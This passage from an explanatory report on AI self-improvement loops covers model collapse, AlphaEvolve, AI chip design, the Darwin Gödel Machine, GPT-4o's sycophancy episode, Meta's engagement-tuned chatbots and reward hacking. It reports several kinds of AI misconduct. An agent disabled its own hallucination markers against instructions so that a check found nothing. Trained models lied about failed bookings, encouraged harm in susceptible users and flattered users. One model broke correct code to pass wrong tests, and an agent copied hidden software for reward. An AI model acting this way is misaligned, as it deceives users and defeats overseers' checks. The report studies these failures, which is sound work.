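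The basic cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and each generation of a model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the one before. There is a 37% chance that the first set won't mention the disease. If it doesn't, no later generation can learn about it. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the output becomes nearly uniform. Each model also learns imperfectly, and later generations copy its errors.

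In the main experiment, a small language model with 125 million weights trained on Wikipedia articles and then wrote text to replace them all. The original model trained again on that text, and the process repeated for several generations. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A penalty for repetition made the models worse. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

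Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet adds to the old text instead of replacing it. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it. The larger training set explains only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

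They also analysed a simple case, in which each model fits a linear relationship to noisy data and generates the data for the next. Taking the first model's error as 1, the later errors are approximately:

| Generation | New data replace old | Larger sets, all synthetic | New data join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The columns are the sums 1 + 1 + 1 + …, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … and 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …. The first two grow without limit, while the third never exceeds 1.65. When data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so its errors have less effect.

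The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping a little original data prevents most of the damage. They also define collapse as the loss of rare cases, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing. A model can lose rare cases even if its error doesn't keep growing. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the later models no longer drew details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories in the language experiment, so it tested whether keeping the original data helps, not whether human writing has a particular benefit.

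Even in the favourable results, accumulation mostly preserves what the first model could do. It gives later models no reason to become much better.

### What separates loops that gain from loops that decay

The odds formula from the first section covers most of these cases. Training on every answer keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the multiplier is one. The share of right answers stays the same on average, but each round loses some rare right answers by chance, and they don't return. Any filter that favours right answers raises the multiplier above one, and such a filter rescued the handwritten digits in Yi and colleagues' experiment.

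A model can filter out only the mistakes it can recognise. Retraining removes those first, and the multiplier then falls back to one. To keep gaining, the loop needs information that the model proposing answers hasn't already absorbed, such as the answer key Chen and colleagues used or the expert scores DeepSeek used. Keeping original data protects against decay, but by itself it doesn't let a model identify which of its answers are right.

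DeepSeekMath-V2 came closest to improving without outside help, because its last two rounds replaced expert scores with many repeated checks. The extra computation can uncover errors that a single check would miss, so the model can again become better at checking answers than at producing them, at least for a while. But the judges were first trained on mathematicians' scores, and mathematicians also confirmed that the automatic labels were sound. Two rounds are too few to establish how long such a loop could run before the judges' shared mistakes outweighed the gains.

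Average accuracy is a poor warning sign. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it rose even as filtering by the model improved its answers less and the model could solve a narrower range of problems. Developers can detect both changes early by using a small set of questions with known answers to measure how much the model's filtering still helps and how many of the questions it can solve at least once in 100 attempts.

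## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs rewritten and tested in a loop

DeepSeek-R1 and most of the self-checking models kept their gains in their weights. A loop can also keep its gains in program code, without changing the weights. A language model edits a program, a computer runs and scores the new version, and the better versions become material for further edits.

### How AlphaEvolve edits a program

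Google DeepMind released AlphaEvolve, a system of this kind, in May 2025. A person gives it a starting program, marks the parts it may change and writes a function that scores any version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. The system picks a program to edit from its store, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background material the person has supplied.
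3. A Gemini model proposes an edit, usually as passages to find and text to replace them with.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. If the result is promising, the system stores the new program with its score.

In one illustration, the prompt contains the current program, which trains an image classifier to 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier version that reached 79.6%. The model suggests making the network deeper and changing the training procedure. The scoring function would then train the new network and measure its accuracy.

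If step 1 always picked the best program so far, the search could get stuck on a design that no single edit improves. AlphaEvolve uses two older techniques to preserve variety. It divides the store into "islands" that evolve largely separately, and it keeps the best program of each type as well as the best overall. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of features that distinguish the types. A short program can then survive even when a longer one scores higher.

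Testing a single program can take up to about 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve gives new programs easy tests first and runs harder tests only on the promising ones. A fast Gemini model supplies most of the proposals, and a slower, stronger one occasionally supplies better ones.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from small models. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of proposals. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve works better with better models, so progress in Gemini can feed back into AlphaEvolve.

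### Results in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for matrices that may contain complex numbers. Methods with even fewer multiplications already existed, but they didn't work on larger matrices.

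Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because a program can use the method at every scale. It can cut a huge matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, cut each block the same way, and continue down to single numbers. Ten levels of cutting are enough for a matrix with about a million rows, and the savings compound:

(48 ÷ 49)¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

That is 19% fewer multiplications, although the actual running time also depends on additions and on moving data around.

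AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, starting from a standard optimisation procedure. The scoring function ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it found. It also rounded every number in a solution to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate solution could not count as exact. The successful search program took 15 edits. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. It presumably fell short on the other two.

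Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find an object with some extreme property. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping. Some improvements were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

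Other researchers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method doesn't depend on Google's software.

AlphaEvolve depends on a good scoring function. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that most of the mathematical experiments took a few hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a slower process, in which experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The loop runs by itself once it has a test, but people may have to revise the test repeatedly after seeing which invalid solutions it accepts.

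### Savings at Google and in Gemini's training

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). Google verified that the circuit still gave the right results before adding it to an upcoming chip.

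A third change sped up the training of Gemini, the model that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, which the software first divides into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them, which made that part of the code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The two percentages also show that this feedback was weak. Code that runs 23% faster finishes in 1 ÷ 1.23, or 81%, of the time. If saving 19% of the time on this code saved 1% overall, the code must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. If every generation of Gemini found another 1% saving, training speed would take about 70 generations to double. Faster training also doesn't make Gemini better at proposing edits unless Google uses the saved time to train it further.

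The gains could add up if AlphaEvolve improved many parts at once. Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) calls the system a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind selected and reported these successes itself, and the update gives no total for how much AlphaEvolve has sped up Gemini's training.

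### OpenAI's models and chip design

OpenAI has also applied its models to chip design. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*, it published the post *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* on 18 November 2026. The post covers forthcoming AMD chips and Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running its models.

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a programming language, so a model can edit them like any other code. For example, a circuit that calculates a × b + a × c needs two multipliers, but one that calculates a × (b + c) gives the same answer with only one. OpenAI claims these gains:

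| Design | Claimed gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, vector unit | About 13% less circuit area | The redesigned circuits worked in the manufactured chip |
| Jalapeño, matrix unit | About 10% less circuit area | The redesigned circuits worked in the manufactured chip |
| AMD flagship graphics processor | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | Synopsys software tested that each rewrite behaved as before and estimated the trade-offs |
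| AMD flagship central processor | A single-digit percentage across key blocks | AMD verified the gain |

One redesigned multiplier in Jalapeño took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacturing and saved others for later versions. OpenAI describes the graphics work as roughly a year's progress in less than five months.

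The 14% figure is harder to interpret than the others. It combines power, speed and area, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. "Up to" means 14% is the best result, not the average. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* notes that the gains apply to individual blocks, so they don't make the whole processor 14% faster, and that OpenAI doesn't say which generations of AMD chips it worked on. *OpenAI ускорила разработку чипов AMD* (2026) adds that the company gives no absolute figures for the blocks.

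OpenAI also hasn't disclosed which model did the AMD work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that the company hasn't disclosed whether the model was modified for the task either. The post also leaves out how many rewrites failed the checks and how much time engineers spent guiding the model. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the year's progress to credit to the model.

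People remained involved in Jalapeño. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, stresses that skilled engineers guided the models. In an October 2025 interview reported in Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's human experts could have found the savings themselves but would have needed about a month. By his account, the models saved time on work people already knew how to do.

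Like the faster Gemini code, a better Jalapeño creates a feedback loop, because it makes the models that helped design it cheaper for OpenAI to run. But this loop is slow. Ho said that Jalapeño took nine months from the first circuit code to the finished design, compared with the usual 18 months to two years, and a factory then had to make it.

To compare successive models, OpenAI had them speed up two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. A design scored zero if it gave wrong outputs in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise its score depended on how many instructions per second it ran on workloads the models hadn't seen. With about 112,000 tokens per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors.

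All five models in the test scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. This is probably partly because the requirements let models leave out features such as performance counters, which do little for speed on the test workloads but may matter in a real product. OpenAI acknowledges this gap and suggests requiring those features and setting a tighter limit on area.

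### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits itself

AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's chip work improve programs separate from the system doing the editing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent edits its own scaffold, the tools and instructions around its language model. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests.

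The first agent had just two tools. One ran commands on the computer, and the other viewed files and replaced them whole. The system then repeated this cycle 80 times:

1. It chose a "parent" from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a programming task the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement.
3. The parent made that change to a copy of its own code.
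4. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks.
5. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive rule favours agents that score well but have few working "children". Each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and already has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. This lets the system build on a weak version whose design may prove useful later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

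The agents worked on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent, full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit (no self-editing) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
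| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive of earlier agents mattered most to the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later version. Self-editing mattered less. When the first agent made every edit and stayed unchanged itself, the system still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points on SWE-bench. Self-editing added the remaining 11. It also seems to have made the agents better at editing, since 51.3% of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit.

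The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, and choosing the best of many agents on so few tasks favours lucky ones. On all the Polyglot tasks, the best agent solved 30.7%, against 14.2% for the first agent. The score still more than doubled, but the gain was almost a third smaller than on the 50 tasks.

Many of the useful changes were ordinary engineering. Agents learned to view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. To find out whether these changes helped only in the original setting, Zhang and colleagues swapped the language model or the tasks:

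| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench, now using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, now using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, now using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, now using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

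The changes made on SWE-bench transferred well. Those made on Polyglot with o3-mini barely helped the two Claude models, so some of these changes probably compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues still count all these results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

The best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the leading human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones. One run took about two weeks. No one approved individual edits, but the researchers kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored changes to the agents' code.

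### A version that gamed its test

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce one kind of false claim. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

To detect this, the agent's software recorded markers whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, Claude was imitating a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for using its tools and avoiding such imitations.

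Over 150 cycles, one version reached 1.67 with methods that partly worked, such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits because it had stopped recording the markers, against explicit instructions, so the check had nothing to find. The underlying problem remained unsolved in that version.

The researchers had hidden the code that did the checking, and they found that such gaming was more common when the agents could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the agent could still edit the part of its own software that produced the evidence. In a self-editing system, the verifier therefore includes everything it relies on, not just the code that computes the score. (The section on reward hacking covers other ways in which models game tests.)

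### Successors in 2026

The original Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by their own scores, on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming is also good at improving itself, which may not be true of every agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent's promise by its "clade", meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a modest score can then rank highly if its descendants do well.

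Hyperagents, another 2026 successor, lets agents edit more than the others do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could rewrite their tools but not the rule for choosing parents or the step in which o1 suggests improvements. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure for modifying agents, and it has produced gains in more than one field.

Making that procedure editable doesn't guarantee faster progress. A better procedure would improve every later round, but testing one takes many rounds, while testing an agent takes only a set of tasks. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the rule for choosing parents fixed. They expected that evolving it could require exponentially more computation.

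### What the loops leave alone

| Loop | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program | Gemini's weights during the search, and the scoring function |
| OpenAI's chip work | The description of a circuit | The behaviour the circuit must have |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and way of working | The language model's weights, the tasks and the archive rule |

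A fixed model limits how much the loop can improve a program because every edit comes from that model. A better scaffold can give the model more attempts, better tools and a way to choose among its answers, but it can't supply ideas the model would never propose or make up for a model that uses the tools badly. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.0% of the tasks with that model and 33.0% with o3-mini. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the score to 59.5% without further evolution.

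The fixed test sets another limit. Once an agent solves every task, its scores can't show whether a new version is better or just different. A circuit that must always give the same answers can shrink only so far. A loop may run out of easily found improvements long before it reaches such limits.

The model limits how far the loop can go unless the loop also improves the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting an agent rewrite the script that trains its own language model, but they didn't try it because training is expensive. Google's loop already does something like this, slowly and with people in charge, since AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of Gemini models and can then use the new ones. The feedback would strengthen itself only if each new model found larger savings than the last, or found them faster, even though earlier models had already found the easiest ones.

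The test would no longer limit the system if the system could write harder tasks as it improved, which Zhang and colleagues also suggest. But self-play systems that set their own problems have often stalled after a few rounds, and a system that controls its own test could get a perfect score without removing markers. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible compromise, in which one part of the system can't be modified and can evaluate and halt the rest. That part would need evidence that the other parts can't edit.

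## GPT-4o in April 2025: learning from users' reactions

A chatbot's environment is the people who use it, and their reactions can serve as its verifier. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' reactions a larger role in training GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised and agreed with users so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

### What OpenAI changed

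OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in newer data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

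As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks about a flawed business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users gives the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.6.

| Weight on users' reactions | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Two changes that each moved 25% of the weight would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would give the flattering answer the higher score. Over many rounds of training, even a lead of 0.05 could teach the model to flatter users regularly.

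OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, went further and said that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because no one understands all the ways it can go wrong (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*).

### Why the tests missed it

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said these users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

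The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing that the training rewarded. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used ChatGPT, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

The people who tried the model by hand came closer to finding the fault. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Khaleej Times reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. The loop therefore included a human check before release, but OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called that the wrong decision.

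The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed its standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting less than a week could affect many people. The restored version also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

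OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if the A/B results looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would go to volunteers first.
- It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

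### Is flattery what people want?

Users can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but often can't tell whether it is right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

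Such preferences can reinforce themselves. If half of a chatbot's users like flattery and come back twice as often as the rest, they will give about two thirds of the feedback used to train the next version, which will then suit them even better. People who feel understood may also bring it more personal questions, for which validation is especially welcome. OpenAI said it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier.

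Other results suggest that people's taste for flattery has limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary version. They also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, which the study attributes to something other than extra sycophancy. Companies may already have tuned their models to roughly the level of agreement users like. The backlash against the April update fits this explanation, since complaints made OpenAI reverse it, although users can only complain about flattery they recognise.

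*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user's claim was true. On false moral or interpersonal claims, it ranged from +23.4 points in one collection to −2.3 in another, so the result depends heavily on who chooses and what they are asked.

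Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a model trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a process in which a reward model, trained to predict people's choices, picks the best of N answers. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and that the reward model scores those answers slightly higher than the rest. If it picks the best of four, 34% of the chosen answers will endorse the belief. If it picks the best of 16, 81% will. The reward model's preference is equally slight in both cases, but a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that endorses the belief.

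Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using AI judges whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when the rules played down those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

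### Training on real reactions at Meta

Meta has published more detailed figures than OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji. Users did this for about one message in 1,000. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts.

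| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in answer after answer, even when the user hadn't finished. Meta's model cut conversations short, whereas GPT-4o had tended to prolong them too much. Either habit could plausibly earn approval, and it would have been hard to predict from the reward alone which one would appear.

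The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts, but hearts were a poor measure of whether an answer was true.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer loop at Meta, which produced 15 generations of a model for chatting with invented characters. The stated aim was to increase engagement. Seven of the eight versions released to the public did so in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Engagement fell with the other, version 12, although a reward model trained on user traffic scored it higher in over 70% of comparisons. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The developers changed the training data and the instructions to human raters, and engagement recovered in later versions.

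Version 12 is evidence that live tests can catch a model that has learned to score well on an inaccurate reward model. But such tests can't catch a model that really does please users in ways that harm them. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained raters for the reward and used predictions of users' behaviour only to help select training examples. They regard using such signals directly in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

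### Manipulation aimed at the most susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much such training could change a model's behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

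| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Support | To encourage it, including violence and drug use |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
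| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded them. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only some of the users rewarding encouragement. The model could identify these users from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When they made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

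A simplified calculation explains why. Let approval be worth +1 and disapproval −1. If 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of good advice, the average rewards are:

- encourage everyone: −0.96
- advise everyone well: +0.96
- encourage only the 2%: +1.00

Singling out the susceptible users gains only 0.04, but no other strategy earns the full reward.

Targeted harm is also hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved scores on those tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried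 to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful behaviour would be rewarded. In that simulation, 2% of users was enough to produce targeting, but the experiment didn't estimate how many real people would reward such behaviour. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful habits. Paid raters are probably harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater that would let it tailor its answers.

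### Adapting to feedback without training

A model can also start seeking approval without any change to its weights, because earlier reactions remain in the text it reads. For example, a model that writes a company's social media posts might see how many replies each one gets. If angry posts get more replies, it may make the next one angrier.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, call this in-context reward hacking, a term they credit to 2024 papers by McKee-Reid and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues. It happens when a model repeatedly revises its work and exploits vague or faulty feedback, moving away from the behaviour that its developers wanted. Their own experiments concern programming, where the effect is easier to measure than in conversation. (The next section covers reward hacking on technical tasks more generally.)

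In one example, a model wrote a program that passed all 16 hidden tests. The researchers had also prepared four visible tests, two of them deliberately wrong, and told the model it had failed one of the wrong ones. The model changed its correct program to satisfy that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and commercial models gave up correct programs in this way. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

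The model would have earned full marks on a test that stopped at its first answer. Testing over several rounds can reveal the decline, but only with a separate measure of quality that the model doesn't see. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the same pattern when one model repeatedly judges another's work, where the judge's score can keep rising while the true quality falls.

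Context can also make a model more sycophantic towards people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when they put a profile of the user directly before the message. It also rose when they included an earlier conversation, even one with a different user, but fell slightly when they included long neutral text. Each test measured only one answer, so it is unclear whether the effect would grow over a long conversation.

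OpenAI responded to the April update partly by offering more personalisation. Letting users choose a blunter personality could reduce flattery, but the result suggests that storing more information about them could increase it. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

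## Reward hacking and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

GPT-4o learned to flatter users because their approval counted towards its score. A model can also exploit a fixed check, such as a set of software tests, by raising its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known early example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

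### An answer that always passes

In the first section's worked example, the verifier made random mistakes, and the share of right answers still rose from 10% to 98.8% in three rounds. Now suppose the model sometimes gives a kind of wrong answer that the verifier never catches. It starts with this mix:

- 10% right answers, of which the verifier accepts 90%
- 5% wrong answers that always pass
- 85% other wrong answers, of which the verifier accepts 10%

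Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 90 right ones, 50 that always pass and 85 other wrong ones. If the developers retrain the model to reproduce these 225 answers, 40% of its next answers will be right. Repeating the process gives:

| Rounds of retraining | Right | Wrong, always passes | Other wrong | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 62.0% |
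| 2 | 58.1% | 35.8% | 6.1% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 40.4% | 0.7% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 45.8% | under 0.1% | 94.6% |
| 7 | 48.9% | 51.1% | under 0.1% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 41.1% | 58.9% | under 0.1% | 95.9% |

The early improvement comes from removing ordinary mistakes. Once those are gone, the verifier does only harm, because it rejects a tenth of the right answers and none of the answers that always pass. After n rounds,

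right answers ÷ always-passing answers = 2 × 0.9ⁿ

Cheating answers overtake the right ones in the seventh round. A rarer cheat takes longer. If it made up only 0.1% of the original answers, it would overtake the right ones after 44 rounds.

If the verifier accepted every right answer, the ratio would stay at 2 and the model's accuracy would level off at about 67%. Rejecting right answers did no measurable harm in Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment, but it becomes harmful when some wrong answers always pass.

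The acceptance rate rises in every round, so developers who watch only that number will think the model is still improving. They would have to grade some of the answers another way to notice the decline after round three.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not look inside. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it into its answer. The copy earned a reward, so the training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that it is hard to distinguish them from acceptable shortcuts, which developers often want a model to find.

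### Does cheating on code affect other behaviour?

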